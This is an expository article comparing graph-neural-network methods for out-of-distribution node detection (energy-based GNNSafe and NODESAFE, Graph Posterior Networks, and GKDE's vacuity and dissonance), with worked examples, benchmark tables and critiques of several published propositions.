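# Out-of-distribution detection with graph neural networks: GNNSafe, Graph Posterior Networks and graph-based kernel Dirichlet estimation compared

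## What does it mean for a node or a graph to be out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). A classifier assigns every input one of a fixed set of labels. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will therefore label a photograph of a lorry "cat" or "dog", often with high confidence. An OOD detector adds a score for how far the input departs from the training data, so that a person or another system can check the doubtful cases.

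A graph is a set of items, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. Graph neural networks (GNNs) classify nodes by combining each node's data with data from the nodes around it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop that screens transactions through their links to accounts, devices and payment tokens. When fraudsters change their methods, the shop's model receives transactions unlike any in its training data. A whole graph can also be unfamiliar, such as a molecule with a chemical scaffold absent from the training data, but most of the research concerns single nodes.

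Three detectors for nodes recur in that research, and they draw on the same few ideas. *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed graph-based kernel Dirichlet estimation (GKDE), which counts labelled nodes as evidence, weighted by their distance in the graph. *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) proposed the model of that name (GPN), which estimates how densely the training data cover the region where a node lies. *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed GNNSafe, which computes a score from the outputs of an ordinary classifier.

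### A citation network and a new subject

Cora is a network of 2,708 machine-learning papers with 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven subjects and has a vector of 1,433 numbers recording which words it contains. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained a classifier on this network with only 20 labelled papers per subject, 140 in all, and had it predict the subjects of others. This is called semi-supervised node classification because the classifier learns from a few labelled nodes and many unlabelled ones.

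If papers on an eighth subject join the network, the classifier will mislabel all of them, because it has outputs for only the seven known subjects. A good detector would give these papers higher OOD scores than papers on the known subjects.

A graph with N nodes has an N × N adjacency matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, X, holds the node features, one row per node. The simplest neural classifier, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), ignores the edges and passes each row of X through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions.

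A GNN uses A as well, through a step called message passing: each node updates its representation with those of its neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling does so by weighted averaging. Its layers follow the rule

H′ = σ(Â H W)

where H holds the current representations (X at the start), W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix Â is the adjacency matrix with a link from each node to itself added and its entries rescaled: the weight between linked nodes i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of links at node i, counting the link to itself. Take a paper with three neighbours, each of which also has three neighbours. Every d is then 4 and every weight is 1/4. After a single layer, three quarters of the weight in the paper's representation already comes from other papers.

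The last layer gives each node a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The links carry a lot of information about the class. On Cora, Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy for the GCN and 55.1% for an MLP. Much of the gain seems to come from the averaging alone. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 53% accuracy for a one-layer network without links, 71% for the same network with one round of averaging, and 80% for a two-layer GCN.

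### Why the neighbourhood matters

Most detectors come from image recognition, which usually assumes that inputs are independent and identically distributed, so one photograph gives no information about the next. This assumption fails on a citation graph because papers tend to cite related papers. A two-layer GCN's prediction for a node also depends on everything within two links of it, so changing the words in a neighbouring paper can change the node's logits. Wu and colleagues therefore define the detector as a function of a node and its ego-graph, which consists of the surrounding nodes within a certain number of links and the edges among them.

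Averaging over a paper's neighbours can make a new subject easier or harder to detect. If papers on the eighth subject mostly cite one another, their neighbourhoods give extra evidence that they are new. But when a single such paper cites only papers on familiar subjects, averaging can make it look familiar too, and can make the papers around it look slightly more novel. Stadler and colleagues therefore separate a prediction "without network effects", which depends only on the node's features, from one "with network effects", which also uses its neighbourhood. A paper with garbled text but ordinary citations is anomalous by the first measure, and may be quite easy to classify by the second.

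Whether neighbours help depends largely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Citation networks tend to be homophilic, since a paper on reinforcement learning mostly cites others on that subject. In a heterophilic graph, linked nodes tend to differ, like buyers and sellers in a trading network. A common measure of homophily is the share of a node's links that go to nodes of its own class. Random linking among three classes of equal size would give a share of about one third, so Cai and colleagues built artificial graphs with a share of two thirds to represent homophily and one sixth to represent heterophily.

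Homophily in this sense concerns classes, whereas a detector depends on how often ID nodes link to OOD nodes. A citation between papers on two known subjects lowers class homophily, but both papers are ID, so averaging their detection scores does no obvious harm. And even when nearly all links in a graph join papers of the same class, the graph can contain a few OOD papers whose neighbours are all ID.

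### What counts as a shift

The eighth subject is an example of a shift in classes. Features can shift while the classes stay the same, for instance if authors adopt a new vocabulary. Structure can also shift, as when the same kinds of paper, with the same kinds of words, begin to cite one another in a new pattern. In practice these shifts tend to occur together, since a new subject usually brings new words and new citation habits.

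Researchers have to choose which of these changes a detector should flag, because the data don't determine it. Cai and colleagues define OOD detection relative to a reference population and a stated target. For example, a paper on neural networks written twenty years after the rest of Cora is ID if the target is new subjects, because its subject is one of the seven, but OOD if the target is anything from outside the original collection. The same method can therefore do well under one definition and badly under the other. This matters when comparing methods, because experimenters construct their test shifts in several ways.

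Detection also differs from OOD generalisation, which aims for correct predictions despite a shift. *CGRL* (2026) is a method for node-level generalisation, so it would succeed on the late neural-network paper by classifying it as "neural networks". A detector with the wider target should flag the same paper as OOD. The two aims can conflict within one network, because a representation that ignores changes in vocabulary helps generalisation but removes the information needed to detect those changes. Generalisation of this kind is impossible for papers on the eighth subject, because the classifier has no correct label to give them.

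In transductive training, the graph contains the unlabelled test nodes while the classifier is being trained. Kipf and Welling trained this way on Cora. Their loss function used only 140 labels, but the averaging used the features of all the papers. In inductive training, the test nodes, or the whole test graph, are absent until training is over, as with papers not yet written.

Experiments with withheld classes are often transductive. Stadler and colleagues remove the withheld classes from the training labels but leave their nodes in the graph, and *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) does the same. In a citation graph, the classifier never receives a label for a withheld subject, but the words of papers on that subject still feed into their neighbours' representations and so influence the learned weights. "Unseen" in these experiments therefore means unlabelled, which is a weaker condition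 than a deployed system would face with papers published after training.

### The simplest detector, and how it goes wrong

An obvious first way to detect OOD inputs is to use the classifier's own confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the largest class probability, and treated a low value as a sign of OOD. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 above, the MSP is 0.67. The method needs no extra training, and according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), it was still not trivial to beat.

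Softmax can exaggerate a classifier's confidence. Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by five raises the largest probability from 0.67 to 0.99, although the order of the classes and the ratios between the logits stay the same. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that high confidence far from the training data is built into a large class of networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between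 the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so its softmax probability tends to 1. The proof requires only the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear function in a region. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, does not help because the gap still grows without limit.

Averaging over neighbours is linear, so the same argument covers a GCN with ReLU units on a fixed graph. The argument requires inputs that can grow without bound, but word indicators only record whether a word is in the paper. For ordinary citation data, the theorem is therefore a warning about a tendency more than a prediction. Experiments on graphs do show this tendency. When Stadler and colleagues replaced the features of a fifth of the nodes with Gaussian noise, far outside the range of word indicators, the accuracy of the competing models fell by more than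 50% while their certainty rose. Confidence can also stay high under milder shifts. The histograms in *CGRL* show softmax confidence concentrated near its maximum both on Cora and on a version of Cora with a shift in the number of links per node.

MSP can still be useful despite this, because a detector only has to rank inputs. A confidence of 91% on noise is harmless if real digits get 99%. In the digit experiment, the ranking was right about 90% of the time.

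### No evidence and conflicting evidence

Low confidence can have two causes. A classifier might give a paper a probability of one third for each of three subjects because the paper combines all three, or because it resembles nothing in the training set. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. The second, called epistemic, comes from the model's lack of knowledge. OOD detection seems to need the epistemic kind, which a single vector of probabilities does not contain.

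The Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over probability vectors, so it can express how uncertain a model's class probabilities are. For K classes it has K positive parameters α₁, …, α_K, and its density at a vector (p₁, …, p_K) is proportional to the product of p_k^(α_k − 1) over all classes. Its mean gives class k the probability α_k/S, where S is the sum of all the parameters. Each parameter is commonly set to 1 plus the evidence for its class, so S grows with the number of supporting observations, real or estimated. Vacuity, the measure of missing evidence that GKDE uses, is K/S.

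Three cases with three classes show the difference:

| Parameters | Evidence added | Mean probabilities | Sum S | Vacuity 3/S | Entropy of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| (10, 1, 1) | 9, 0, 0 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

With Dirichlet parameters (1, 1, 1), every probability vector is equally likely, which represents having no evidence. With (10, 1, 1), the distribution concentrates near certainty for the first class. With (10, 10, 10), it concentrates around equal probabilities because there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts. Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, has the same value for (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10), and so does MSP, but vacuity is ten times higher in the first case.

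*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) explains why an ordinary classifier loses this information. If we read exponentiated logits as Dirichlet parameters, softmax returns the Dirichlet mean, which depends on the parameters' proportions but not on their sum, S. For example, logits of (0, 0, 0) correspond to parameters of (1, 1, 1), and logits of about (2.3, 2.3, 2.3) correspond to (10, 10, 10), but both give each class a probability of one third. The standard training loss depends only on these probabilities, so it doesn't directly constrain S, and the network need not give unfamiliar inputs a small S. A method that relies on S therefore needs another way to make it meaningful.

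The literature measures epistemic uncertainty in more than one way. Stadler and colleagues use the negative of the total evidence, so less evidence means higher uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues use mutual information, which is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and they treat vacuity separately. They argue that mutual information cannot distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence because it is low for both. That seems too strong for the three cases in the table, whose Dirichlet distributions give mutual information of 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03. The case with no evidence still has the highest value, although the values span a much narrower range than those of vacuity.

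The best kind of uncertainty for detecting OOD nodes may depend on the shift, so it is not safe to equate "epistemic" with "OOD". *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026) tests an ensemble of GCNs, in which several networks make separate predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty was better at detecting nodes from withheld classes, scoring 0.83 against 0.67 for epistemic uncertainty, where 1 is perfect. Epistemic uncertainty was better for nodes with Gaussian noise as features, scoring 0.58 against 0.02. A plausible explanation is that papers on a new subject often fall between the known subjects, where the classifier splits its probability among several classes, while extreme noise leads to the overconfident predictions that Hein and colleagues described.

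### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of detection. If 95% of nodes are ID, a detector that never flags a node as OOD is right 95% of the time. Researchers mostly report three other metrics. To illustrate them, suppose MSP gives three ID nodes confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two OOD nodes 0.90 and 0.70.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID node has a higher confidence than a random OOD node, with a tie counted as half. With ID nodes at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 and OOD nodes at 0.90 and 0.70, there are six pairs. The ID node has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.80 against 0.90, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would still be 5/6 if they were all above 0.9 in the same order.

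An AUROC below 50% means that the detector ranks pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples in the wrong order more often than not. Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 33.6% for MSP on Twitch, a dataset of social networks of game players from different regions. The classifier tended to be more confident about players from the unfamiliar regions.

AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, takes the base rate into account. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of OOD nodes that the detector catches. If we rank the nodes from lowest confidence to highest, the first (0.70) is OOD, so precision is 1 when recall reaches one half. The second (0.80) is a false alarm. The third (0.90) is OOD, which brings recall to 1 and precision to 2/3. The average of 1 and 2/3 is 0.83, which matches the AUROC by coincidence. If we replace each ID node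 with ten copies, the AUROC stays at 0.83, but ten false alarms now come before the second OOD node, so precision there drops to 2/12 and the AUPR falls to 0.58. AUPR figures from test sets with different shares of OOD nodes are therefore not comparable. AUPR also depends on which group is the target, and is 0.92 for the original five nodes when the target is ID.

FPR95 is the share of OOD nodes that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID nodes; lower is better. With only three ID nodes, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it is 0.80. The detector then accepts the OOD node at 0.90 but rejects the one at 0.70, so FPR95 is 50%. Cai and colleagues point out that some studies reverse the definition and report the share of ID nodes wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD nodes. That version gives 33% on the same five nodes.

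## How does GNNSafe find unfamiliar nodes with an ordinary classifier?

GNNSafe starts with a GNN trained to classify nodes using only ID labels. It converts each node's logits into a single number, the energy score, then averages these scores across linked nodes. GNNSafe treats nodes with high final energy as OOD.

### From logits to energy

The energy of a node with logits z₁, …, z_K is

E = −log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

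where log is the natural logarithm. Logits of (4, 1, 0) have exponentials of 54.6, 2.7 and 1. These add up to 58.3, so the energy is −4.07. Logits of (1, 0.5, 0.5) give a sum of 6.02 and an energy of −1.79. The second node has the higher energy, so the detector ranks it as more likely to be OOD. The largest exponential usually dominates the sum, which makes the energy roughly minus the largest logit. With three classes it is never more than log 3, or 1.10, below that value.

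*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed this score for image classifiers as a replacement for MSP. The logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. For (4, 1, 0) that is −4.07 + 4 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.94. Liu and colleagues argue that adding the largest logit weakens the signal, because familiar images tend to have lower energies but larger top logits, and the two partly cancel. In one of their examples, a classifier of animals and vehicles had a softmax confidence of 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number. The energies were much further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

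Across six sets of OOD images, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% on average, and it fell on two sets. Energy therefore led to far fewer OOD images being accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, but it hardly improved the overall ranking of ID against OOD images.

### The classifier as a density model

In an energy-based model, a function E assigns a number to every input x, and the probability density of x is proportional to e^(−E(x)). Common kinds of input have low energy and rare ones have high energy. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that any softmax classifier can be read this way. They begin with a joint density for inputs and classes:

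p(x, y) = e^(z_y(x)) / Z

Here z_y(x) is the logit of class y, and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Summing p(x, y) over the classes gives p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z, where E is the energy score defined above. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the ordinary softmax probability of class y. On this reading, the node with energy −4.07 lies in a region about ten times as dense as the region around the node with energy −1.79, because e^2.27 is about 9.7.

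How closely this implied density resembles the real one depends on training. The logarithm of p(x, y) is log p(x) + log p(y | x), and ordinary classifier training improves only the second term. Grathwohl and colleagues also trained the first term, using a sampling procedure that lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images generated by the model. Liu and colleagues left this step out of their detector, and Wu and colleagues left it out of GNNSafe.

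In *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that GNNSafe's energy was never trained to model the data. In their example, points in a plane form eight clusters, and an energy computed from classification logits fails to trace them. In *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) prove that the normalizing constant Z is infinite over the hidden representations that feed a linear last layer, so the energy doesn't define a proper density there and can be very low far from the training data.

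These objections count more against interpreting energy as a density than against using it to rank nodes. Training the density explicitly does not guarantee a better ranking. When Grathwohl and colleagues tested their model on house numbers, its log p(x) reached an AUROC of 0.67, while MSP from an ordinary classifier reached 0.93. On photographs of faces, the density did better, with 0.75 against 0.62 for MSP.

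### Averaging energies over the links

Wu and colleagues compute the energy from the logits of a GCN, so it already depends on a node's neighbourhood. They worried that a classifier trained on few labels would give unreliable energies, and borrowed a remedy from label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along the links of a graph. GNNSafe spreads energies instead, by the rule

E⁽ᵏ⁾ = a E⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + (1 − a) D⁻¹A E⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

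The vector E⁽⁰⁾ holds every node's original energy. A is the adjacency matrix, this time without links from nodes to themselves, and D is a diagonal matrix holding each node's number of neighbours. The product D⁻¹A E therefore gives the average energy of each node's neighbours. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a node's own energy keeps. The rule has no learned weights, and by default it runs for two steps with a set to 0.5.

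Suppose the node with energy −1.79 has two neighbours, each with energy −4.07. After one step, its energy is

0.5 × (−1.79) + 0.5 × (−4.07) = −2.93

The second step uses the neighbours' updated energies, which depend on their own links. If each neighbour has three other neighbours at −4.07, its energy rises to −3.78 in the first step. The second step then lowers the original node's energy from −2.93 to −3.36.

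The detector declares the node OOD if this final energy is above a threshold. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts a large share of ID data, such as 95%. With a threshold of −3, the detector would label the example node OOD after one step but ID after two. The second step therefore corrects the label if the node is an unusual ID paper, but makes it wrong if the paper is on a new subject.

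The final score also uses information from farther away in the graph than the classifier's prediction does. A two-layer GCN uses nodes up to two links away, and two rounds of averaging extend this to four.

In Proposition 2, Wu and colleagues show that a single step lowers a node's energy if its neighbours' average energy is lower than its own, and raises it if their average is higher. This follows from taking a weighted average, although the printed proof has an inequality sign the wrong way round. Neighbouring scores therefore move closer together, but the proposition doesn't establish that ID and OOD scores move apart. With enough steps, every node in a connected graph approaches the same energy. When Wu and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 64 on Cora, AUROC first rose and then fell.

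### Does training lower the energy of familiar nodes?

Proposition 1 is the main theoretical argument for using energy at all. It states that gradient descent on the classification loss will "overall" decrease the energy of ID nodes. For a node whose correct class is y, the loss is

−log p_y = −z_y − E

Minimizing the second term alone would raise the energy, so the result depends on both terms. A gradient descent step raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. Wu and colleagues follow Liu and colleagues' argument that the correct class dominates the energy, so raising its logit lowers the energy.

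This can be checked for a node whose logits are free to move independently of other nodes. During a very small step, its energy changes in proportion to

−p_y(1 − p_y) + (the sum of p_c² over the incorrect classes c)

This expression is never positive when the correct class has the highest probability, but it can be positive when the classifier is wrong. For example, the logits (1, 0.5, 0.5) give probabilities of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27. The expression is −0.10 if the first class is correct, so the energy falls, and +0.08 if the second class is correct, so the energy rises. Proposition 1 is therefore a reasonable description of nodes that the classifier gets right, but it is not guaranteed to hold for every ID node. It also does not cover OOD nodes, and training could lower their energies too because the same network weights produce their logits.

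A second problem, the logit-shift objection, is that the training loss alone does not fix the level of the energy. Adding 3 to every logit of the second node turns (1, 0.5, 0.5) into (4, 3.5, 3.5). This leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged but lowers the energy from −1.79 to −4.79. The node's energy is now below the confident node's −4.07, so the detector ranks the two in the opposite order. Two classifiers with identical predictions and losses can therefore be very different detectors. Grathwohl and colleagues had pointed out the same freedom in the logits and used it to represent the density of the inputs, but they also trained that density.

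In practice, a network cannot shift each node's logits independently, because all nodes share its weights. The last layer has one weight vector per class, and the gradients of the loss for these vectors always add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the vectors at its random starting value. A node's average logit depends on this sum and on the node's hidden representation, so random initialization partly determines it.

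A node's average logit can still carry useful information. With only two classes, energy and MSP would rank nodes identically if every node had the same average logit. On Twitch, which has two classes, energy without averaging reached an AUROC of 51.2%, against 33.6% for MSP. The two classifiers also differed slightly in accuracy, at 68.7% and 70.4%, so some of the gap may come from separate training runs, but the rest must come from differences in average logit between nodes.

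### Setting the level with known OOD nodes

GNNSafe++ is a version of GNNSafe that trains with OOD exposure, meaning extra nodes known to be OOD. It adds a second loss to the classification loss:

total loss = L_sup + λ L_reg

L_reg = mean over ID nodes of max(0, E − t_in)² + mean over OOD nodes of max(0, t_out − E)²

L_sup is the classification loss, E is the energy after averaging over links, and λ sets the weight of the new loss. The margins t_in and t_out are target energy levels, with t_in below t_out. If t_in is −5 and t_out is −2, then at an energy of −4 an ID node adds a penalty of 1 and an OOD node adds a penalty of 4. An ID node below −5 or an OOD node above −2 adds nothing.

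Liu and colleagues designed this loss for images. They also tried a single term that only required a gap between ID and OOD energies, but found that the energies did not settle even when the gap was stable. Using two separate margins sets the overall energy level, which the classification loss does not determine.

Proposition 3 is meant to rule out a conflict between the new loss and classification. It states that if a model minimises L_reg, with ID energies below t_in and OOD energies above t_out, then its softmax probabilities also minimise L_sup. The proof takes the best possible classifier and adds a constant to each node's logits to bring the energies to the required values, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is the same shift that weakens Proposition 1.

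As stated, the proposition is too strong. Logits of (6, 6, 6) have an energy of −7.10, which satisfies a margin of −7, but they give every class a probability of one third. The proof supports a weaker claim, that a flexible enough network can satisfy both losses at once. The experiments are consistent with this, since accuracy on ID nodes hardly changed between GNNSafe and GNNSafe++. It went from 70.4% to 70.2% on Twitch and from 53.4% to 53.5% on ogbn-Arxiv, a large citation network.

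The benefit of exposure varied widely. On Twitch, with players from one extra region as the known OOD nodes, AUROC rose from 66.8% to 95.4%. On ogbn-Arxiv, with ID papers from before 2015, exposure papers from 2015 and 2016, and test papers from after 2017, it rose from 71.1% to 74.8%. On Cora with withheld classes, it was 92.8% both with and without exposure.

GNNSafe++ also needs more tuning. Wu and colleagues searched over three values of t_in, four of t_out and three of λ, and found that performance depended heavily on λ, whose best value varied by dataset. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) includes both GNNSafe and GNNSafe++ as baselines, with margins and λ set separately for each dataset.

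### NODESAFE: limiting extreme energies

Known OOD nodes are often unavailable. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, propose NODESAFE, a method for stabilising the energies without such nodes. They are concerned that, because energies have no upper or lower limit, a shift in one node's logits can produce an extreme score, which averaging passes on to its neighbours. For example, an ID node with an extremely low energy can make an OOD neighbour appear ID.

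NODESAFE adds two terms to the training loss. The first, L_bound, concerns the length of each node's logit vector, ‖z‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared logits:

L_bound = mean of (‖z‖ − M)² / M

where M is the average length over all nodes. The second, L_uniform, has the same form but uses the sum of a node's logits instead of the length:

L_uniform = mean of (Σz − S)² / S

where S is the average sum. By default, L_bound has a weight of 0.999 and L_uniform a weight of 0.001.

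Both terms discourage the shift from (1, 0.5, 0.5) to (4, 3.5, 3.5), which raises the length from 1.2 to 6.4 and the sum from 2 to 11. Length alone does not completely determine the level. Subtracting 4/3 from each of the original logits gives (−0.33, −0.83, −0.83), which has the same length and softmax probabilities but an energy of −0.46 instead of −1.79. The sum distinguishes these two cases, since it changes from 2 to −2. However, L_uniform is flawed as printed, because it becomes negative when the average sum S is negative and then rewards a wider spread of sums.

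Yang and colleagues also derive limits on the energy for logit vectors of equal length, but their lower limit is wrong. For three classes and a length of 5, it is −3.99, but logits of (5, 0, 0) have that length and an energy of −5.01. The correct lower limit for K classes and length M is −log K − M, or −6.10 in this case. Equal lengths therefore do keep the energy bounded, but within a wider range than they calculated.

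The table gives FPR95 in per cent. The first three rows are averages over Cora and two other citation networks, Citeseer and PubMed.

| Source of the OOD nodes | GNNSafe | NODESAFE | GNNSafe++ | NODESAFE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated links | 64.2 | 35.8 | 52.9 | 30.2 |
| Randomly mixed features | 47.2 | 29.2 | 42.3 | 26.6 |
| Withheld classes | 34.6 | 27.9 | 32.3 | 25.1 |
| Later papers (ogbn-Arxiv) | 87.0 | 84.3 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
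| Other regions (Twitch) | 76.2 | 47.0 | 33.6 | 3.4 |

NODESAFE++ is the version with OOD exposure. Yang and colleagues' headline result is for randomly generated links, where FPR95 fell by 28.4 percentage points without exposure and 22.7 with it. The improvement is much smaller for withheld classes and later papers, which are closer to a new subject joining a citation network.

The Twitch average also hides a large failure in the Russian region. NODESAFE cut FPR95 from above 90% to about 25% for players in the Spanish and French regions, but FPR95 rose from 44.0% to 90.2% for players in the Russian region. Making the energies more uniform evidently removed something that helped GNNSafe detect those players.

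Yang and colleagues also tested the two terms separately. Averaged over the three kinds of OOD nodes on Cora, FPR95 was 47.6% for GNNSafe and 26.0% for NODESAFE. It was 32.1% with L_bound alone but 77.6% with L_uniform alone, far worse than with neither term. Most of the gain came from L_bound, which equalises the lengths of the logit vectors. The results support the concern about extreme scores, but they are weaker evidence that logit shift in particular caused the problem, because L_uniform targets the shift most directly and failed when used alone.

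The terms also work better when added once the classifier is good. When Yang and colleagues added them at the start of training, both detection and classification got worse. Even with the default schedule, ID accuracy on ogbn-Arxiv dropped from 53.4% to 51.2%.

### Which versions work on a trained classifier

GNNSafe and the plain energy score are post-hoc methods, meaning they compute their scores from an already trained classifier. Both work with any GNN that outputs logits.

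| Method | Needs known OOD nodes | Change to training |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | No | None |
| GNNSafe | No | None |
| GNNSafe++ | Yes | Adds the margin loss |
| NODESAFE | No | Adds L_bound and L_uniform |
| NODESAFE++ | Yes | Adds the margin loss, L_bound and L_uniform |

Some later methods try to correct the energies without retraining. Fuchsgruber and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the hidden representations of each class's training nodes and raise the energy of nodes far from all the Gaussians. In *Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace many errors to OOD nodes with unusually large hidden representations, and rescale the last layer's class weights to a common length. Chen and colleagues instead train a separate energy model on the hidden representations, without averaging over links.

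Using GNNSafe on an existing classifier requires access to its logits and the graph. Class probabilities are not enough, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. A company that receives only probabilities from an outside supplier's model could compute the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but not the energy.

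## How does GKDE measure missing evidence from distances in the graph?

GKDE gives each node a Dirichlet distribution based on the labelled nodes around it. Each labelled node adds evidence for its own class, and it adds less the more links separate it from the node being scored. A node with little total evidence has high vacuity, which GKDE treats as a sign that the node is OOD.

GKDE stands for graph-based kernel Dirichlet distribution estimation. It is easy to confuse with kernel density estimation (KDE), a standard way to estimate how dense the data are around a point. KDE centres a small curve, often a Gaussian, on every training point and averages the curves' heights at the point of interest. GKDE also adds up Gaussian curves centred on training points, but it measures distance in links and keeps a separate total for each class. It also does not divide by the number of training points,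 so duplicating every labelled node would double the GKDE evidence but leave the KDE estimate unchanged. GKDE produces Dirichlet parameters for a node rather than a probability density over inputs.

### Vacuity and dissonance

Zhao and colleagues take two measures of uncertainty from subjective logic, a theory of reasoning with incomplete evidence. If e_k is the evidence for class k, the belief in that class is b_k = e_k/S. The beliefs and the vacuity, K/S, add up to 1, so vacuity is the share that the evidence leaves unassigned. Stadler and colleagues point out that vacuity ranks nodes in the same order as −S, because K is the same for every node. The two scores therefore have the same AUROC.

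Dissonance measures conflict between classes. For a pair of classes, the balance is

Bal(b_i, b_j) = 1 − |b_i − b_j| / (b_i + b_j)

which is 1 when the two beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. Dissonance combines the balances of all pairs:

dissonance = Σᵢ bᵢ × (Σ_{j≠i} b_j Bal(b_i, b_j)) / (Σ_{j≠i} b_j)

The fraction is the average balance between class i and the other classes, weighted by the other classes' beliefs. If those beliefs are all zero, the fraction counts as zero. Parameters of (10, 10, 10) give beliefs of 0.3 each and a dissonance of 0.9. Dissonance is 0 for both (10, 1, 1), where all the evidence favours one class, and (1, 1, 1), where there is no evidence.

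Dissonance can never exceed the total belief, so vacuity and dissonance sum to at most 1. A node can have high dissonance only if it has plenty of evidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore expected vacuity to identify OOD nodes and dissonance to identify ID nodes that the classifier gets wrong. On Cora, as they expected, vacuity was better at finding OOD nodes (AUROC of 87.6%, versus 75.5% for dissonance), and dissonance was better at finding misclassified nodes (82.4%, versus 70.6% for vacuity). Zhao (2022) drew the same conclusion in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, and *EVINET* (2025) describes a later network with a separate module for each measure.

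### Turning distances into evidence

Let d be the number of links on the shortest path between a node and a labelled node. The labelled node adds this much evidence for its class:

g(d) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−d² / (2σ²))

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1 on every dataset. A labelled node then contributes 0.242 at a distance of one link, 0.054 at two, 0.0044 at three and 0.00013 at four. For each class k, GKDE sums the contributions of the labelled nodes in that class to get the estimated evidence ê_k, then adds 1 to get the estimated Dirichlet parameter α̂_k.

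Suppose there are three classes, with one labelled node of the first class, one of the second and none of the third. The table shows the result for an unlabelled node at various distances from the two labelled nodes.

| Distances to the two labelled nodes | Evidence for the three classes | S | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.242, 0.054, 0 | 3.296 | 0.910 | 0.033 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.054, 0.054, 0 | 3.108 | 0.965 | 0.035 |
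| 4 and 4 | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0 | 3.0003 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Even the nearest of these positions leaves vacuity at 0.91. A node would need about 37 labelled neighbours of the same class to reach the (10, 1, 1) of a confident prediction. On Cora, a paper has about four neighbours on average, and only 3% of the papers have labels when training uses four subjects with 20 labels each. Vacuity from GKDE must therefore be close to 1 for nearly every paper. This does not lower AUROC, but the values are not probabilities that a node is OOD.

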